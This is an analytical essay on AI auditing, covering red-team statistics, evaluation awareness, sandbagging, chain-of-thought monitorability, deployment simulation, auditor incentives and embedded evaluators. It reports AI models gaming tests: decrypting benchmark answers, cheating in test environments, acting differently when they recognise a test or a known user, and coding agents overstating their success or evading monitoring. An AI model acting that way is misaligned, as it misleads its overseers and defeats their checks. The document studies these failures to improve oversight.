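Published test sets are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of prompts for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The largest had 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score on it still allows a failure rate of up to 0.14%. The paper calculates that a model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of getting through the 520 prompts of a set called AdvBench without a failure. The sets are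 better at catching common faults. A set of 299 prompts has a 95% chance of exposing a 1% failure rate, and seven of the eight sets are at least that big. The paper recommends that developers publish the upper bound on the failure rate next to a clean result, which would require no extra testing.

The formula can also make a sample look more informative than it is. Suppose an auditor writes 60 questions and words each one in 50 different ways. If the model treats all the wordings of a question alike, the 3,000 trials count as only 60, and the bound is 5% instead of 0.1%. Repeating the same prompt has a similar drawback. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers per model to the same 90 prompts. Repetition is a good way to find prompts that fail only occasionally, but it reveals little about other prompts.

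A person, or more often another AI model, also has to notice the failures. If the grader spots only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its capability tests and treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss cases.

Attackers are a bigger difficulty, because they don't choose their prompts at random. A prompt that turns up once in ten million ordinary conversations may work every time for someone who knows it, and that person can post it online. So a bound from a random sample applies to accidents and everyday use, but hardly at all to determined misuse.

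Risk also depends on how severe each failure is. A single usable recipe for a nerve agent could do far more harm than a thousand rude replies a day. For the most severe harms, no realistic number of clean trials would put a reassuringly low upper bound on the failure rate, so auditors need other evidence, such as whether the model contains the relevant information at all.

### Whether a test measures the danger it names

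A test has construct validity if it measures the thing it is supposed to measure. For example, a test of whether a chatbot is honest about being an AI might consist of asking it, "Are you a robot?" AISI asked 784 people from 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to a machine, and only 31% asked directly. Earlier research had relied almost entirely on direct questions written by researchers or by other models. When AISI tried the more varied human questions on 23 models, the phrasing and the context mattered more than which model it was testing. A perfect score on the direct question would therefore have been accurate and nearly useless. (Even the new questions came from imagined situations, so they are still one step away from real use.)

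A high score can also reflect a different skill from the one a test is meant to measure. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers instead of searching for the information as intended.

A safety test with poor validity can make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models studied did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but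 telling it the right or the wrong objective shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions. These tests therefore partly measured how well a model could guess what the tester wanted.

### Elicitation and later changes

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for example by improving the prompts, supplying tools, allowing more time to reason, or fine-tuning. It matters most when an auditor wants to conclude that a model cannot do something dangerous. The model may have failed only because the testers gave it a clumsy prompt or stopped after a week. After release, many more people will try to draw out the same ability, some for months with better tools.

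Auditors can report a negative result more modestly by describing what the testers tried, as in "Four biologists could not get the model to design a virus in three weeks, using these tools." Readers can then judge how hard the testers tried. "The model cannot design a virus" is a much broader claim because it covers every possible attempt. Auditors can draw stronger conclusions when a model falls far short of the capability being tested. If it fails at simple laboratory planning even after fine-tuning and generous hints, a clever prompt is unlikely to make it an expert.

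Elicitation is harder still if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. Models have become considerably more capable since that finding.

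Searching harder for bad behaviour can make failure rates less comparable between models. Anthropic warns that the failure rates from its audits are only rough, because its researchers were deliberately looking for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models. A model with a lower rate might be better behaved, or the researchers might not have found the scenario that would make it misbehave.

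Even when an auditor elicits a model's behavior well, the result applies only to the system tested. In AISI's study of whether models disclose that they are AIs, adding one instruction to conceal this cut the disclosure rate to below 30%, even in the models that had performed best. Any business that builds a product on a model could quickly add such an instruction without changing the model.

### Models that recognise a test

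Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug works the same way whether or not it is being tested.

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments on a model's internals. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic weakened some of the features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising them.

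Newer models may be more sensitive to being told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that offered a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment. Hsu and Arnesen, by contrast, found that simply announcing an evaluation changed little. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both could be right, and an auditor can't assume that one model's reaction to being tested will carry over to the next.

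Developers have begun to measure how often evaluation awareness occurs, but they also need to measure how it changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from automated audits, a judge model concluded that internal signs of test awareness had shaped something the model chose to do, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without that estimate readers can't tell whether the audits make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

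#### The Transluce study

Models may also adjust to the person they are talking to. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at the non-profit lab Transluce tested this in *User awareness in frontier models* by giving models the same tasks under different user names. They used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. They supplied an email address and a short note on the user's background through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The model had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests. Each task used the same set of about 100 items for every identity.

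The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said than with ordinary users, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a hard problem. It also graded 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale and, in the ethical dilemmas, reasoned before answering 4 percentage points more often. On average, it did not refuse these users' requests less often.

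The effects were much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues think these effects are an accident of training and stress that they are not evidence about the people involved.

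They then compared how 24 models from six families responded when the user appeared to be Askell and when the user appeared to be an ordinary person. Confidence was lower with Askell in 22 of the 24 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of cases and the Chinese model GLM-4.6 in 64%. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. An auditor who reads the reasoning of most of the newest models would therefore find almost no sign that the name had affected their behaviour.

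There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers ran a small pilot first and scaled up the tasks that showed an effect. They dropped several that did not, including one in which the model judged whether a transcript contained cheating. The dropped tasks tended to have more objective answers. A shift of one or two points in stated confidence would also be unlikely to change an audit's conclusion.

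But a model might recognise auditors. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the study on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, the second-largest effect came from an invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, the AI safety group whose chief scientist helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The same invented person ranked only 37th on Claude. Auditors can easily adapt the study's design to check for this by running part of their tests under ordinary names and addresses and seeing whether the results change.

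#### Reasoning that auditors can read

Auditors can also read the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but this evidence is getting worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on AISI's tests of frontier models before release. It finds that many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows. It adds that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

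In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, while later stages of training can increase its control over what it writes. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

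An auditor who finds incriminating reasoning in a model's output still has strong evidence against the model. Reasoning that looks innocent has never proved that a model is safe, and it is weaker evidence now than it was a year or two ago.

### Sampling real use or building better tests

Researchers disagree about how auditors should test models. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that test environments can't be trusted alone and that auditors must sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling real interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

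Chiodo's approach does find problems. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with AI programming agents and found severe cases of agents overstating their success in about 2% of sessions and severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about another 2%. But the agents were already working on people's code by then, which is Steinhardt's point.

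OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate how a model will behave in real use before it is released. The company takes recent conversations with an old model, deletes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Graders count the bad answers to forecast how often they will occur after release, and the company later checks the forecasts against what happened. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The models also seldom identified the simulated conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them that way, compared with 5.4% of genuine conversations and nearly all of the traditional tests.

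*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports mixed results. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all 20 types, however, it did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21.

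Simulation can also miss rare faults. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, a fault could occur almost five times a day and stay below that limit. The conversations used in simulation also come from users of the old product, so they may not show what people will try once the new model can do more.

The best conversations for these tests are private, which is a further problem for outside auditors. When OpenAI instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations, its average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. The WildChat results were worse but still useful, and an outsider could run the same test without asking the developer for users' conversations.

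Some evidence also supports building better tests. After a model caused incidents inside OpenAI, the company turned the failures into new tests and found that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues, however, that nobody can confirm that a test is realistic without deployment data, which testers lack before a release.

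The two methods seem to have opposite strengths. Sampling can estimate how often common faults occur but will miss rare and novel ones, while hard tests can uncover a rare fault without showing how often it will occur. OpenAI itself calls simulation a complement to adversarial testing. The dispute matters more for outside auditors, who may have to choose one method because they have limited time and often lack access to real conversations.

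### Which conclusions survive

No later test can undo a finding that a model did something dangerous. To judge how much that finding matters, Anthropic suggests asking whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way outside an audit.

Tests can also establish an upper limit on the failure rate if the auditor states the conditions. "Fewer than one failure in 1,000, with 95% confidence, for this version, on a random sample of last month's conversations" is a sound conclusion. If the sample was made up of invented prompts, the limit applies only to those prompts.

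Comparisons between models are less reliable than they appear. If a new version fails half as often as the old one on the same test, it may be safer, or it may be better at recognising that it is being tested. An auditor can partly separate these explanations by changing the cues that reveal the test and checking whether the difference in failure rates persists.

Safety tests mostly cannot establish that a model is safe, that it has no hidden aims, or that it cannot do a particular dangerous thing. The main exception is when a model falls far short of a dangerous ability despite serious efforts to draw it out, and even then the auditor has to assume that the model isn't deliberately underperforming.

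Conclusions about the company, such as whether it ran the tests it promised and reported the bad results, are more reliable than conclusions about the model, because they don't depend on how the model behaves under observation. Much of what the middle AI Assurance Levels offer is of this kind. But a developer can follow all its rules and still release a dangerous model if those rules depend on tests that the model recognised as tests.

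## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditors

An auditor who finds a problem can lose a client by reporting it honestly. In many industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement called "auditee pays". Frontier AI developers also choose their outside assessors and sometimes pay them.

### How auditee pays bends findings

A company that can choose its auditor can shop for a lenient one, which can weaken audits even when every auditor is honest. If auditors differ in strictness and companies tend to hire the more lenient ones, the stricter ones lose work and eventually leave the business, so the average audit gets weaker.

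An auditor who already has the contract has to think about the next one. If money is all that matters to the auditor, a false clean report pays whenever

chance of losing the client × value of the client > chance of being caught × cost of being caught

Suppose, with invented figures, that future work for the client is worth $5 million to the auditor, and that an unfavourable report has a 40% chance of ending the relationship. Reporting honestly that the client has failed then costs the auditor an expected $2 million. If a false favourable report has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $10 million, the expected cost of lying is only $500,000. Few auditors consciously decide to lie, but audits involve many judgement calls, and the same incentive pushes all of them in the client's favour.

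Most remedies change one of these terms. If somebody other than the client assigns the auditor's next job, an unfavorable report no longer puts much work at risk. If inspectors recheck three reports in ten and catch every false one among them, a false report costs the auditor an expected $3 million, which is more than an honest report costs.

A client can also control which questions the auditor asks or what the public gets to read, without changing the auditor's conclusions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Another person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which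 leads to arguments and redactions. For example, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information as commercially sensitive, but auditors need computing records to check for undeclared training runs.

Staff also move between auditors and the companies they audit, and an auditor who hopes to work for a client one day has a reason to be lenient. In AI, evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of experts, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Experience at a developer helps evaluators know where to look, so a complete ban on movement would exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

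Shared beliefs can matter as much as shared employers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long supported AI safety work. Critics might suspect such evaluators of exaggerating the danger, or of going easy on old friends inside the companies. Rules about money can't settle either suspicion. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes that companies bring in several organisations with different viewpoints and encourage them to make their disagreements known.

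The letter also says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they examine. On the day it appeared, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would attack its newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. This relationship fails the letter's condition. It also fits poorly with the criteria Anthropic published a month later, under which evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but its programmers might depend on Claude Code.

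Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and said it was paying directly because neither source existed yet. That is a reasonable justification for paying directly, but not for choosing a firm with so much other business at stake.

Evaluators who take no fee can also depend on a developer. METR has relied mostly on donations, but it cannot study an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. If a harsh report leads the developer to invite another evaluator next time, METR loses the access it needs most. That access is the "value of the client" in the inequality for such an evaluator.

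### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from factory pollution in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of a two-year randomised experiment in the state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state pollution regulator.

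The sample consisted of 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds and reviews evaluations of development programmes, 233 of them entered a new system, and the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
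3. Independent agencies rechecked a random selection of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, when the true emissions were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, 29% of these auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

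Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to give a plant a false pass. If the old rate was 29%, the new rate would be roughly 6%.

Plants in the new system then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. This was a modest reduction, equal to about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The cuts came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose now that the regulator received accurate figures.

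Few other studies of auditing trace the effect from the auditor's incentives to the harm itself. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the headline result doesn't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central pool, for example, might see a much smaller effect.

#### What carries over to AI

Pooled funding should transfer most easily. Frontier developers are few and rich, so a regulator could collect a levy from each without much trouble. The levy would have to be compulsory, because if five developers made equal voluntary contributions, one that disliked an audit could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget.

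Random assignment is harder because AI evaluators specialise, whereas Gujarat's auditors all did much the same job. It would make no sense to draw lots between SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and a firm that tests computer security. A public body could still choose among the organisations qualified for each task, or pick a second reviewer at random to check the first one's work.

Rechecking works well for soot because a second team can measure the same chimney. In AI, a second team could rerun tests on a saved version of the model to check the published results. It would have more trouble rechecking a judgement that the company's managers take warnings seriously. For the same reason, an accuracy bonus would be safe only for findings that someone can later confirm. Paying auditors for every alarming discovery would encourage false alarms.

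The Gujarat experiment also took place under a regulator that could already punish the plants, and better audits gave it better information to act on. The result gives little reason to expect that honest auditors alone would have reduced pollution. Frontier AI developers often face no regulator that can punish them for what an audit finds.

### Enron and the auditors' auditor

Financial auditing relied for decades on the idea that auditors would protect their reputations. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had a strong reputation to protect. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was hiding debts in outside partnerships, and it collapsed in December 2001.

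Carl Bass, a member of Andersen's professional standards group, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off the account. As the investigation of Enron advanced, Andersen staff shredded documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost no business left.

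Concern for reputation failed to restrain Enron's auditor partly because a firm doesn't make decisions as one person. The partners who ran the Enron account gained directly from keeping the client happy, while the loss fell on tens of thousands of colleagues who had never worked on it. An AI evaluator would have the same weakness if its head office were careful but one of its teams were too friendly with the developer it evaluated.

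Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects accounting firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. A compulsory levy on listed companies provides most of its funding. The act also bans most consulting for audit clients, makes the lead partner hand over the account after five years, and requires a one-year gap before an auditor takes certain senior jobs at the client. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose accounts are being audited, now hires the auditor.

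The United States continued to let audited companies pay their auditors but added supervision, with mixed results. The board reported that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates overstate the problem because the board deliberately picks riskier audits, but they are still disappointing after two decades of inspection. Without the inspectors, though, nobody would know about most of these failures, because the companies involved hadn't collapsed.

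An inspector of AI auditors could likewise demand their working papers, rerun some of their tests and ask why a worrying result in the draft was missing from the final report. Inspectors would be hard to recruit, because many of the people who could check METR's work are employed by METR, a rival or a developer. They would also need to see the same secrets as the auditors, and developers already hesitate to show these to one outside organisation.

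A government supervisor may also lack independence. CAISSI, the US government's AI safety centre, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that CAISSI's staff were informally reporting to a White House office. A body that answers to politicians who want a quick release or dislike a particular company may distort findings as badly as a paying client would.

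### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place | Difficulty in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The fee no longer comes from the company under audit | The company's choice of auditor and control of access | With few contributors, each has leverage unless payment is compulsory |
| Assignment by a public body | Companies cannot shop for leniency | Political pressure on the body that assigns | Few auditors are qualified for any one job |
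| Ban on financial ties | No shares or consulting income to protect | The audit fee, and the need for future access | Many large firms use or resell the developers' products |
| Cooling-off period | No immediate move from auditor to client | Friendships and shared beliefs | Scarce experts may refuse the work |
| Accreditation | Fewer incompetent auditors | A competent auditor's wish to please | No settled test of competence exists |
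| Auditor of auditors | A greater chance that a false report comes to light | Who chooses and pays | Inspectors need rare skills and access to secrets |
| Audit standards board | Less freedom to pick an easy method | Whether auditors apply the method honestly | Standards age within months |

Pooled funding and public assignment together address the cause of the problem, while most of the other remedies limit its effects. They are also the remedies that developers cannot adopt by themselves, which may be why voluntary schemes tend to start with bans on financial ties. These bans are worth having, and Illinois has written an independence rule into its frontier AI law. But the bans are not a complete solution, because the audit fee is itself a financial tie.

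Anthropic seems to accept some of this. According to The Decoder, the company proposed a legal framework in June 2026 that would require each large developer to hire an outside evaluator financially independent of it. The proposal includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, meant to stop "evaluator shopping". If a public body ran that system and made the final decisions, the proposal would go much further than anything the company has done voluntarily. But developers could still look for the most lenient evaluator if they were allowed to choose any with an acceptable rating.

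#### Who should write the standards

Auditors also need to agree on what counts as a good audit. Manheim and colleagues argue that multiple inconsistent standards make matters worse, because companies can pick whichever they like or ignore them all. They propose a permanent AI audit standards board that would keep revising audit methods as the technology changes. This differs from ordinary standard-setting mostly in that one body would control the rules and could update them without waiting years for the next edition.

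A standards board is only as independent as its members. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating one for the industry, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Developers know more than anyone about how their systems fail, so a board that excluded them would make elementary mistakes. But if developers control the board, they can write a standard they all already meet, and even the strictest auditor would have to pass them. Public members could help prevent this if they have enough votes and enough technical support to disagree.

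### Regulatory markets and IVOs

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more radical arrangement called regulatory markets. Government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. A regulator that failed to deliver the required outcomes would lose its licence.

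A private regulator is attractive because it could pay market salaries and update its methods every month, while governments struggle to hire AI experts and take years to change a rule. Competition might also lower the cost of compliance and produce better tests.

Companies would choose and pay their own licensed regulators, which could give those regulators the same incentive to be lenient as auditors paid by the companies they audit. Hadfield and Clark rely on government to prevent the regulators from competing on leniency, by measuring their results. That could work for car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but it works much less well for catastrophes. A lenient regulator of biological risks and a strict one might have the same perfect record for ten years, and the first evidence of a difference could be an epidemic. Government would have to inspect how the private regulators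 do their work, which requires some of the expertise it was hoping to do without.

The market would also be tiny. A private regulator with one or two frontier developers as customers might have to close if it lost one, so in the earlier inequality the value of the client would be the value of the regulator's entire business.

In the United States, the idea has mostly led to proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that government licenses or recognises to check AI developers or systems against set requirements. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, was an early version. As first drafted, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Virginia's HB 797 took up the IVO model.

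Legal protection gives developers a strong reason to volunteer. It also makes a lenient certificate far more valuable to them and leaves people who are harmed to bear part of the loss when a certificate is wrong. An IVO scheme with such protection therefore needs stricter control of the verifiers than one without it. Developers could lose the protection whenever they withheld information from their IVO, and an IVO that had been careless could be made to pay part of the damages.

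California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would regulate AI auditors rather than developers. Auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before conducting audits that state law requires, and the public would have a way to report their misconduct. This is closer to a professional register than to a regulatory market. A register cannot stop an auditor from trying to please a client, but it creates a record that later clients, journalists and courts can check, and makes it possible to remove an auditor from the register.

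A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, takes the same approach. Experts outside the AI companies would judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill because it would create a market for this work and draw in engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers. This hope is reasonable, since the shortage of independent experts weakens almost every remedy in the table. But a bigger market would improve audits only if the buyers wanted strict ones. Developers mostly want the certificate, while insurers might want strict audits because they lose money when a certified company causes a disaster.

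### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed giving outsiders much more access to frontier developers while still letting the developers choose them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on every frontier developer to host embedded evaluators permanently. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He presents this as the first step of a plan to slow AI development, since companies that agree to slow down need a way to know whether the others have done so. He committed Anthropic to the step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

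Evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

In the negotiations that Reuters described in October, the companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One idea was to have company staff watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

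Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic said that METR had started work and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, says that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

A company can give up its veto over conclusions and still remove secrets from the text, so these accounts don't necessarily conflict. But the difference between the two depends on who decides what is secret. One way to handle this is the approach METR took in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. There were five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR saw the hidden passages, told readers the stated reason for each redaction, and said whether it thought that reason was accurate. It also suggested a better label for one of them. Readers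 still had to trust METR, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic alone. An outside arbitrator could add a further safeguard by settling disagreements between the two sides, because otherwise the company that holds the secrets makes the final decision.

#### The risk of capture

Critics of embedding fear capture, in which examiners come to see things as the examined company does. Evaluators who spend months in the same offices make friends there, hear the staff's justifications at length, and learn which questions annoy people. Amodei's precedent for embedding is the resident supervisors at large US banks, and their experience shows how capture can happen. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings in which some of her fellow supervisors seemed very reluctant to confront the bank. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012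 and denied that her criticism of Goldman was the reason. An AI developer can replace its evaluators, which Goldman could not do with supervisors who worked for a public authority.

Some protections for trade secrets would increase the risk. An evaluator allowed to work at only one developer at a time would depend on that developer for all its access, and would lose the chance to notice that a competitor handles the same problem better. A time limit on each posting would be safer than an exclusive relationship. Rotating individuals while keeping the same evaluation organisation in place might preserve most of what the team has learned, but it would not end friendships between the leaders of the evaluator and the developer.

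In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to the comparison with banks for a different reason. He argues that bank supervisors have influence because government can impose serious penalties, and that METR has no such backing. He also points out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. An outside team working inside the company could reassure investors at a time that is very convenient for Anthropic, whether or not the team changed anything.

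Karpf is right about the penalties, but embedding auditors can still be useful without them. METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March and found weaknesses that the company hadn't known about, and a company that wants to fix such weaknesses doesn't need to be threatened. Embedding without penalties works worst when safety conflicts with profit, and the public needs it most in those cases.

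On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He thinks the agreements may well satisfy the weaker White House accord, which OpenAI has also signed.

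Evaluators themselves are wary of being used for show. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they get too little access or money, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This would make capture easier to spot, because a published verdict on a precise claim can be shown to be wrong, while calling a company's safety culture "encouraging" is too vague to disprove.

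*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A law could impose the penalties that Karpf finds missing and stop a developer from ending the arrangement after a bad report. It would do much less to prevent capture if each developer could still choose its own evaluators.

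## Who is consulted and what their participation changes

An independent auditor can still miss harms to people the auditor has never met. Stakeholder review is meant to catch these harms, because affected people often notice a fault before experts do. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) gives the example of Twitter's image-cropping software. Users noticed that it was biased, and in 2021 the company published the code and offered cash prizes to outsiders who could demonstrate further harm.

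People with opposed interests can also check one another. A publisher will look for loopholes that a developer would happily leave in a copyright rule, and the developer will point out if the rule is impossible to follow. This works only if both have the time and information to take part.

Participation may also make rules more legitimate. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI should follow principles that people widely regard as fair, since nobody can settle which moral theory is true. People who dislike a rule may accept it if they had a fair chance to influence it. But a fair procedure can still produce a bad rule, so legitimacy is not evidence that harm has fallen.

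### Degrees of participation

Suppose a developer plans a companion chatbot for teenagers. If it publishes the chatbot's rules before release, it is informing people. If it asks parents, teachers and teenagers for comments but can ignore what they say, it is consulting them. If their representatives can vote on matters such as the minimum age, it is sharing the decision with them. If the release needs their consent, they hold a veto.

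*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) describes a guide for teams that build AI systems, which uses a slightly different scale. The lowest level, consultation, resembles ordinary user research. At the next level, inclusion, people outside the development team influence the product, and at the highest, collaboration, they help decide what it is for. The guide also includes questions about whether participants could disagree, and whether they could withdraw without harm to themselves or their communities.

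A consultation can have more influence than its place on these scales suggests if somebody has to answer the comments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) received more than 60 submissions on its published draft, and the final version explains how the working group used them. Universities, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the submissions. The working group kept the final say, but a critic could see whether it had dealt with an objection, which might achieve more than one vote on a committee of nine.

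Auditors seem to recommend involving affected people much more often than they do it. Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people in and around algorithmic auditing, of whom 56 had worked on an audit. Of the 46 auditors who answered a question on the subject, 19 (41%) called it critical to involve those most at risk of harm. Only two (4%) supplied a link to documents showing that they had done so.

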